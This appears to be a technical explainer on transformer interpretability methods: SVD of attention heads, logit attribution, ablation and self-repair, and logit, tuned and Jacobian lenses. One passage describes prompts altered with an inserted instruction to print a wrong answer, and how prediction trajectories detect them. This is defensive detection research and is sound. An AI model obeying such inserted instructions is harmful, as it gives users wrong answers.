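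To test the channels, the researchers set one singular value to zero and ran the edited model. They measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. Removing the best-connected part of one head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. When they instead kept only one part of each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-connected parts and to 0.04 with the parts that had the largest singular values, so the strongest direction in a head's weights was evidently not the one that mattered for this task.

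Because each part writes along a single line, Merullo and colleagues could also replace a head's output with a chosen point on that line. Moving the point in one direction made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and the opposite direction made it avoid the second. This held for 100 prompts with each order of names, so the signal encodes the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself.

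Changing attention doesn't guarantee a change in the answer, so they also exchanged the signal between prompts that differed in the relevant name. This removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Other researchers had optimized a direction for this purpose, and it did somewhat better than the singular vectors, which needed no such training. It removed 111.5% of the difference, and the model switched names in 45.1% of cases.

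The same channels help with a harder task. A prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing object. One direction could steer attention only to the first or last object. Three directions together gave each object its own region of the space, but the regions began to fragment at about nine or ten objects. When the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct position, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This required knowing the answer's position, so the result shows what the channel can control but isn't a practical way to fix the model.

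*Beyond Components* (2025) likewise found that a single name mover contains several overlapping functions along different singular directions. It reports that some of these directions remain hard to interpret.

### Finding the directions that a prompt uses

A composition score depends only on the weights, but a model may use different directions on different prompts. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore decomposed the QK matrix and looked at actual inputs. With u_k now on the query side and v_k on the key side, the attention score before scaling is

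```
x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)
```

GPT-2's query and key biases fit into the same formula if every vector gets an extra entry of 1. The score is the sum of 64 terms, and a few large positive ones usually account for it. The method treats the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would be noise and the signal would be 9 + 6 = 15, close to the full score of 14. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Random passages of ordinary text gave similarly small numbers.

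Franco and Crovella trace a circuit backwards with these terms:

1. Start at a name mover that puts more than half of its attention on one token.
2. Find the singular directions that make up the signal for that pair of tokens.
3. Project the output of each earlier head at the two tokens onto those directions, and keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total.
4. Repeat from each of these heads if it also attends mainly to one token.

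Tracing needs only one run of the model per prompt, while path patching also needs runs on altered prompts. On 256 prompts for indirect object identification, the directions matched the heads' known roles. A previous-token head mostly used one direction, while a duplicate-token head used many because it must compare whole tokens. After the researchers kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit identified in a 2022 study, and the trace included 69% of that circuit. The additional heads could be errors or parts that the 2022 study missed.

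Franco and Crovella tested connections by subtracting the signal from the residual stream or adding it a second time. In almost all cases, subtracting it made the model worse at choosing the correct name, and adding it generally made the model better. The changes were tiny. When they altered only the later head's input, the cosine similarity between the altered input and the original was generally above 0.999. The method still omits MLP layers and attention spread over several tokens, and Franco and Crovella think their rule for separating out noise may be too permissive.

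### Attention-causal communication

The next step was to ask which signals a head needs in order to attend where it does. This is the aim of attention-causal communication (ACC), which searches for a small set of signals whose removal would make the head stop attending to a chosen token. Its first version selected directions and earlier components separately, and it replaced softmax with a linear approximation. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, changed both in a method called ACC++. It works as follows:

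1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual vector into the outputs of all earlier components, including the embedding and MLP layers.
3. Project every output onto every singular direction of the head's QK matrix, so that each combination is one candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

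For a head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, there are 105 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives 6,720 candidates at each token. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It takes the whole softmax into account, because a signal that adds 3 to the score of every token leaves the attention weights unchanged and shouldn't count as a cause. ACC++ runs these steps for the query and key sides, then repeats them for the earlier heads it finds. For models with biases or rotary position encodings, it transforms the token vectors first, so each head still has a single QK matrix to decompose.

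The resulting circuits for indirect object identification are much smaller than those from ACC, especially in Gemma-2 2B:

| Model | ACC: components | ACC++: components | ACC: connections | ACC++: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

These are averages per prompt. Most of the signals use a single singular direction. The search only checks attention, but removing some of the signals often also hurt performance on the task.

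Franco and colleagues then had a language model write a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest. In a second test, they counted a signal as interpretable if a judge model matched its description to such texts more often than to random ones. This is a fairly low bar for an explanation, since the description only has to do better than chance. The share of interpretable signals was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The lower share in Gemma suggests that results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models.

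Tracing single prompts also revealed differences that averaging would hide. GPT-2 used different circuits depending on the order of the names, while Pythia's circuits depended more on small changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many components but often sent different signals between them, so two prompts can use the same heads in different mechanisms.

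### Where singular vectors mislead

SVD may not recover a model's features, because singular vectors must be orthogonal and features need not be. Suppose a head copies two features whose directions, f and g, have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Its matrix is f f^T + g g^T. SVD returns the directions of f + g and f − g, with strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is one of the features. Even if f and g are orthogonal, SVD cannot single them out when their strengths are equal, because any rotation of the pair gives an equally valid decomposition. If the strengths are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the two directions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid the orthogonality requirement by learning simple parts of each weight matrix that may overlap and outnumber its dimensions.

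A large singular value means that a matrix can have a large effect on a suitable input, but its effect on real text also depends on how closely the inputs align with the read direction. A part with strength 10 contributes 0.1 if the input's dot product with its read direction is 0.01, while a part with strength 1 contributes 0.5 if the dot product is 0.5. This explains how the strongest parts of the inhibition heads could be almost useless for choosing a name.

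The spectrum also depends on choices made before the decomposition. For example, merging layer normalization's learned scales into the next matrix changes that matrix's singular values and vectors. If a matrix multiplies a coordinate by 10 but normalization has already multiplied it by 0.1, the combined weight is 1. Franco and Crovella merge the scales into the weights for this reason.

Projecting into the vocabulary adds another distortion, because the expanded matrix gives a token that almost never occurs as much weight as "the". In Millidge and Black's lists, the first singular vector usually had very common tokens at one end and very rare ones at the other, and little other meaning.

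## Direct logit attribution, and direct versus total effects

Projecting a singular vector through the unembedding shows which tokens a head could promote. Projecting the vector that the head writes on a given prompt shows how much it promotes those tokens there. Researchers call this second projection direct logit attribution. It works for every component because the final residual vector is the sum of all their outputs.

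### One term per component

Let c_k be the output of component k at the last position, with the embedding counted as a component. Let u_t be the row of W_U for token t, and let P stand for subtracting the mean of a vector's entries. Apart from a constant that comes from biases, the logit of t is

```
logit_t = u_t · ( γ ⊙ P x ) / σ = Σ_k c_k · d_t          d_t = P( γ ⊙ u_t ) / σ
```

This is exact as long as σ keeps the value it had in that run. But σ depends on every component, so a term only approximates the effect of changing its component.

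Softmax ignores anything that raises all logits equally, so a large term for a single token may not affect the prediction. The difference between two logits removes whatever they share:

```
logit_t − logit_s = Σ_k c_k · ( d_t − d_s )
```

This example uses the prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary, and a hypothetical model with a residual stream of width 4. Every entry of γ is 1, and the row of W_U is (3, 0, 3, 0) for "Mary" and (3, 3, 0, 0) for "John". Three components write the outputs below. The sum of these outputs has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so σ is 3.

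| Component | Output | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head | (1, −3, 1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| MLP layer | (2, 1, −1, −2) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sum | (5, −3, −1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The MLP layer raises the logit of "Mary" by 1, yet it works against the correct answer because it raises "John" by 3.

A head's output is itself a sum over source tokens, so its term splits further:

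```
head's term = Σ_j A[i,j] ( d_t − d_s )^T W_OV x_j
```

Suppose that the head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8, "John" 0.1 and the other tokens 0.1, and that full attention to each would contribute 5.5, −5 and 1 respectively. Multiplying each contribution by its weight gives 4.4, −0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 4.

### Large terms that cancel

In a real model, most of the terms cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, treated every MLP neuron and every channel of every attention head as a component. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. In a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, they added up to twenty times the net.

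The number of components "responsible" for a prediction therefore depends heavily on how one counts them. In Oskin's model, the 53 components with the largest contributions add up to 90% of the net sum, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values takes 23,971. The smaller count leaves out thousands of terms that cancel. Removal experiments support the smaller count to some extent, since removing the top 13 or so components typically changed the predicted token, while removing random components rarely did.

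Some terms cancel because one component erases another's output, as some heads do in the four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Suppose a head's output contributes a term of +2 to a token's logit, and later heads erase 90% of that output. The later heads' terms would add up to −1.8. Attribution would then show one head strongly promoting the token and several strongly suppressing it, although the later heads may only be freeing space in the residual stream.

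### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use three definitions from causal inference to describe what happens when someone replaces a component's output:

- The total effect is the change in the logits when all later components react to the replacement.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
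- The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its original output but the later ones take the values that the replacement would give them.

If σ is fixed and the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the component's attribution term with the sign reversed. Only components at the last position can have a direct effect on the prediction there, because information from any other position has to pass through an attention head.

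A simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification has three heads. Head S signals which name to avoid, name mover N copies the other name, and B is a backup head. Y is the logit difference, and the variable S is 1 normally and 0 when head S is removed.

```
S ──→ N ──→ Y          N = 4 S
│     │     ↑          B = S ( 3 − 0.75 N )
│     ↓     │          Y = N + B
└───→ B ────┘
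```

| Head removed | N | B | Y | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | | | |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| N | 0 | 3 | 3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |

Direct attribution gives S no credit, although the model can't choose between the names without it. N gets all the credit, yet removing it costs only a quarter of the difference. (The direct and indirect effects add up exactly here, but they need not when a model is nonlinear.)

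A component's total effect can also be near zero because a later component cancels its output or replaces it after ablation. McGrath and colleagues give a toy case of each, in which the first component writes x. If a later component always cancels what the first one writes, the output is zero with or without the first component. If a later component instead writes x only when the first one fails, the output is always x. The total effect of the first component is therefore zero in both cases, and telling them apart requires comparing the later components' direct terms before and after the ablation.

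### Ablation, path patching and the replacement value

Ablation measures the total effect, since everything after the replaced component runs as usual. Path patching measures the effect along one chosen connection, from a component A to a later component B:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, but hold all other components at their original outputs. Record the input that B would receive.
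3. Run the original prompt once more, give B the recorded input and let everything after B react.

If B is the unembedding, the second step already gives A's direct effect. If B is an attention head, the researcher can change its query, key or value input separately.

The result of both methods depends on the replacement value. Suppose a head's term is 5 on this prompt, 3 on average and 1 on some other prompt. The direct effect is −5 if we replace the head's output with zero, −2 if we replace it with the average, and −4 if we replace it with the output from the other prompt. Replacing with zero also removes the part that the head writes on every prompt, while replacing with the average removes only what is specific to this one.

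Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three choices on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, a replacement value v amounts to the dose

```
λ = 2 (m − v) / Δ          m = (a + a′) / 2          Δ = a′ − a
```

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about the answer, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to its mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes past a full swap, and +2 on the false one, which strengthens the neuron's signal for "false".

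The choice of replacement seems to matter less for finding the most important components. In Oskin's model, removing the largest contributors changed the prediction about equally often (within seven percentage points) with all three replacements. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer ranked highest for factual recall in GPT-2 small with every replacement it tested.

### Self-repair

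Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for an ablation. In an early example, from the 2022 study of indirect object identification, backup heads partly took over from ablated name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these backup heads contributed only 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model, though it put 29% of its attention on the correct name. Its contribution rose to 0.21 after the main name movers were removed.

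McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, a response they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

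The 2022 study suggested that models learn such backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout but still has backups, so dropout isn't necessary for them to form.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many late heads, but the amount varied widely between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

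Part of the repair comes from the final normalization. Removing a vector that points along the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so σ falls and the remaining terms grow. If S is the scale before the ablation, S′ the scale after it and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, then

```
Δlogit = ( S/S′ − 1 ) · logit + ( S/S′ ) · ΔDE
```

For a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They describe this figure as a rough indication, and it depends on limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

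The distortion is smaller for a logit difference, because 2% of a difference of 2 is only 0.04. For a similar reason, Oskin recommends measuring the predicted token's lead over its closest competitor. When he used raw logits in GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative, which makes no sense.

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to individual neurons that partly erase a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda don't give the overall share of repair they account for, because small changes in the experiment could change it.

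Attention heads can do the same. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token the model is already about to copy from earlier text. Ablating the heads that predict the token leaves this head with less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks.

Retrieval heads, which fetch information from the context, seem to affect backup heads and copy-suppression heads through different paths. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more as more retrieval heads were removed, and copy suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to the later heads. Copy suppression weakened again, but the backup heads' contribution hardly changed, so backup heads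 must respond at least partly to something that reaches them through other components.

### Does anything switch on?

Comparing an intact model with an ablated one can't show whether a backup switches on when a signal disappears or has opposed the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the signal's strength in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict on whether a statement was true. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold, while the effect of a constant opposing connection should change linearly with the signal.

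Most responses were nearly linear. Of 81 later neurons and singular directions, 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those moved against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In the circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

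This is good evidence against a switch in these cases, but the main experiment covers only one task, and the researchers chose the directions because those directions promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, but they removed the outputs of heads, which often shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping a neuron's value need not shorten it.

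Opposition between components also appears without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two outputs had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If they are equally long, the later output cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the next layer does respond to it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

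Attribution terms and ablations therefore can't substitute for each other. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors in his model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their terms. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit requires only knowing which components matter, and that a few usually matter far more than the rest. Imperfect repair will rarely hide those few, though it can change whether borderline components are judged to matter.

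### Following credit beyond the last step

Direct attribution gives no credit to heads that only steer other heads. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, extend it backwards with a method called UNPACK, which needs one run of the model and no interventions. It starts with the direct terms and treats them as credit:

1. Divide a head's credit among the source tokens, and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, according to how much each supplied.
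2. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced it. For a head, a third of the credit goes to each of the query, key and value inputs.
3. Repeat this for the earlier components until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

Cancelling terms are a problem here too. If two components supply 10 and −9, their sum is 1, and dividing each by the sum would turn one unit of credit into 10 and −9 units. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of absolute values, which is 15.2 in this case, so the shares are about 0.66 and −0.59.

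In the first of three comparisons between the method and other evidence, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component affects later attention scores and neurons, then cut those connections in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a connection's score and the damage from cutting it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. This supports the connection scores, but not the credit that the method passes back from a particular prediction.

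In the next test, on 100 indirect object identification prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave S-inhibition heads the most credit among the heads that feed the name movers' queries, as the 2022 study had found with path patching. It also recovered the other connections from that study that Chen and colleagues checked. Finally, they deleted input tokens in order of credit and measured how fast the prediction deteriorated. UNPACK scored 0.085, about the same as the best existing method (0.084), while a random order scored −0.001.

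The rankings of heads leave out layer 0, whose components received a lot of credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third name, which removed the task, the layer-0 components kept their credit. Heads from the known circuit, especially those in layers 2 to 6, appeared much less often among the credited inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layer-0 components act like a constant bias and that a large contribution doesn't prove a component is necessary. They needed a matched prompt without the task to distinguish this bias from contributions necessary for the task, and some tasks don't have such a prompt.

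## Reading intermediate layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The projection behind direct logit attribution also works on the whole residual vector at any layer. A lens is a fixed map from a layer's residual vector to a score for every token. Researchers use lenses to see what a model has computed partway through its layers.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens reuses the model's own last steps. Let h_l be the residual vector after layer l, and let norm stand for the final normalization:

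```
model's logits:   W_U norm( h_l + outputs of all later layers )
logit lens:       W_U norm( h_l )
```

The logit lens treats the outputs of later layers as zero. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using mainly the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of width 1,600.

In this model, the lens gave readable guesses at most depths. The guesses were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then became words of roughly the right type. By the middle layers, the model's eventual top token usually ranked near the top. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was first "million" and later a comma, though the text continued with "billion". In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this series of per-layer distributions a prediction trajectory.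 The trajectory converges smoothly, which suggests that the layers gradually refine a guess.

The input token, by contrast, stopped being the top prediction almost immediately. After the first layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input, which fits the large rotation that Chang and Bergen later measured in the first layer of GPT-2 large. But in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word in a form that the lens doesn't show, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information present.

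### Why the logit lens fails on some models

The logit lens works only if a direction means the same thing at layer l as at the end of the model. According to nostalgebraist, we can expect this because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. But a model could rotate the stream from layer to layer and still compute the same function.

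Take a stream of width 2 without normalization, a vocabulary of two tokens, and later layers that together rotate the stream by 90 degrees:

```
unembedding:          "hot" = (1, 0)      "cold" = (0, 1)
vector at layer l:    h = (3, 1)
later layers add:     (−4, 2)
final vector:         (−1, 3)
```

The logit lens gives "hot" a score of 3 and "cold" a score of 1, so "hot" gets a probability of 88%. The model's actual prediction is "cold", with 98%. Multiplying h by the rotation matrix before unembedding corrects the error:

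```
R = 0 −1        R h = (−1, 3)
    1  0
```

Some real models seem to have this kind of problem. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar to GPT-2, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a modified lens that kept the model's last layer. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

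They also tested whether the logit lens favours particular tokens. They averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared the lens's averages with the model's by KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters is only 0.0068 bits. Because of this bias, we can't treat the lens's predictions across layers as a belief that changes in response to new evidence, since anyone who knows the bias can predict much of the change.

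One cause is that the later layers' outputs don't average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the final layer normally receives. Another is representational drift, a gradual change in how the layers represent the same features. Belrose and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the coordinates vary together. Two outlier coordinates dominated the comparison from layer 4 on. With those coordinates excluded, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance.

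### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

```
tuned lens(h_l) = W_U norm( A_l h_l + b_l )
```

The vector can replace the average of the missing outputs, and the matrix can undo the drift. In the two-dimensional example, the right values are A = R and b = 0. Belrose and colleagues start each map at the identity and train it to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next token, training doesn't reward the map for predicting that token better than the model does. The lens also keeps the model's unembedding, so for GPT-2 small it would train about 590,000 weights per layer instead of the 38.6 million in a new unembedding.

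On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and much less bias than the logit lens. A map trained for one layer usually performed only modestly worse on nearby layers. The drop in performance was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78 between drop and similarity), which supports drift as an explanation. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

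A trained map can predict the output from information that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, finding them one at a time and requiring each to be orthogonal to those before it. They then removed each direction from the model's own residual stream by setting the component along it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

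A second test replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another input and compared how the outputs of the lens and the model changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Prediction trajectories can also be used to detect altered prompts. Belrose and colleagues inserted an instruction to print a wrong answer into prompts for nine multiple-choice tasks. An outlier detector trained only on normal trajectories detected the altered prompts almost perfectly on five of the tasks. However, an existing method that uses only one middle layer's activations did at least as well on most tasks, so these results don't show that detection requires following predictions through the layers.

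The trajectories also gave a measure of a question's difficulty, the number of layers after which the top answer no longer changes. Questions that took more layers tended to be ones the model learned later in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks compared, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of them.

### Skipping the intermediate steps

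The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, so it may show that answer too early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers renumbered from 0 to 100. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave only meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed "Mars" followed by "red".

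Early layers often contain enough information to guess what kind of token will come next. The tuned lens then ranks the likeliest token of that kind first and pushes the intermediate concept down the list. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the vector b_l made its distributions almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage at these depths therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every input.

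A lens that anticipates the output is useful for measuring how early a prediction becomes available, but it is a poor guide to the intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no training. It measures how a small change to an intermediate vector would change the final-layer vectors:

```
J_l = average of  ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t    over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

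J-lens(h_l) = softmax( W_U norm( J_l h_l ) )
```

The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row a and column b is the rate at which coordinate a of the final vector changes with coordinate b of the intermediate vector. The average includes effects that reach later positions through attention. A word can therefore rank high because the vector makes the model more likely to use it later, even if it is unlikely to be the next token. Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens.

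Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivative over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Each prompt takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each dimension of the stream, which would be 768 backward passes for GPT-2 small. After that, applying the lens takes one matrix multiplication. For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped the derivative at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise. The derivative normally includes changes in the attention patterns, but a version with frozen patterns gave similar results.

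The comparison of the lenses used six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations and larger on the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the intermediate words for associations and rhyme. As few as ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses.

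The lenses ranked in nearly the reverse order on how well they predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the model. In the last few layers, all three gave the same readings.

### Exchanging one concept for another

A word's appearance in a lens doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the residual vector. At layer l, each token's direction is its row of the matrix W_U J_l. To swap two concepts, they wrote part of the residual vector as a combination of the two tokens' directions and exchanged the coefficients. If a vector contains 4 times the "spider" direction and 1 times the "ant" direction, the edited vector contains 1 times the first and 4 times the second, and the rest of the vector stays the same.

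On a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, with random replacements of the same kind, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. Swaps along the directions of the other two lenses succeeded considerably less often.

Swapping the "spider" direction could have worked only because that direction contained some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model evidently used the concept before computing the answer.

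The success rate depended heavily on the concept. In another experiment, the researchers made the same swaps in prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed to match the swap in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or its internal directions for them don't match those of the number tokens.

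Concepts don't always correspond to single tokens, which is a general limitation. The J-lens has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and a reader must recognize "prompt" and "injection" as one concept. To find directions for longer words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations in contexts where each word was about to appear. This method worked equally well for words of one to four tokens but, like the tuned lens, sometimes showed the answer too early.

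A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens is mostly noise, either because the early layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the lens can't read it there. Some later readings make no sense either. (Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the J-lens directions work like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.)

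### What the average measures and what it hides

A Jacobian for a single prompt is exact for tiny changes to that prompt's vector, but the lens applies the average to the entire vector. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when this is justified. Let y be the average of the present and future final-layer vectors. Among all linear readouts W h + b, the one with the smallest average squared error has

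```
W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)^−1
```

If the intermediate vectors follow a normal distribution, this W is exactly the average Jacobian. The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average Jacobian into a correlation between y and the slope of the log-density of h. For a normal distribution with mean μ, that slope is −Cov(h)^−1 (h − μ), which gives the formula for W.

A one-dimensional example shows that whether the average slope equals the best linear slope depends on the distribution of inputs. Let y = h³, with slope 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the best linear slope are both 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the best linear slope is 0.6.

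In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-normal activations and from nonlinearity both shrank towards the last layers, which may explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers. The J-lens is still not equivalent to the tuned lens, which targets only the prediction at the present position, uses a different measure of error and has a constant term.

Averaging also loses effects that change sign with context. Suppose a direction marks a clause as negated. After praise, it lowers the logit of "good" by 2, and after criticism it raises it by 2. If both contexts are equally common, the average effect is 0, so the lens shows no connection with "good", although the direction affects that word every time. If praise makes up three quarters of the cases, the average is −1, which is too small after praise and has the wrong sign after criticism. Neither more prompts nor training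 can fix this, because any single linear map gives the direction the same effect everywhere. The Jacobian of an individual prompt would keep the sign, but it wouldn't show what the direction does in general.

### Variants and outside tests

The average also gives some pairs of positions much more influence than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

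They then built a J-lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. On the same kinds of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, compared with 18.7 for the standard lens. Results on the two-step questions didn't improve, and keeping only 1% of pairs lowered the average. The researchers also removed each position's effect on itself, hoping to separate next-token predictions from other concepts, but this weakened both. They describe the work as in progress.

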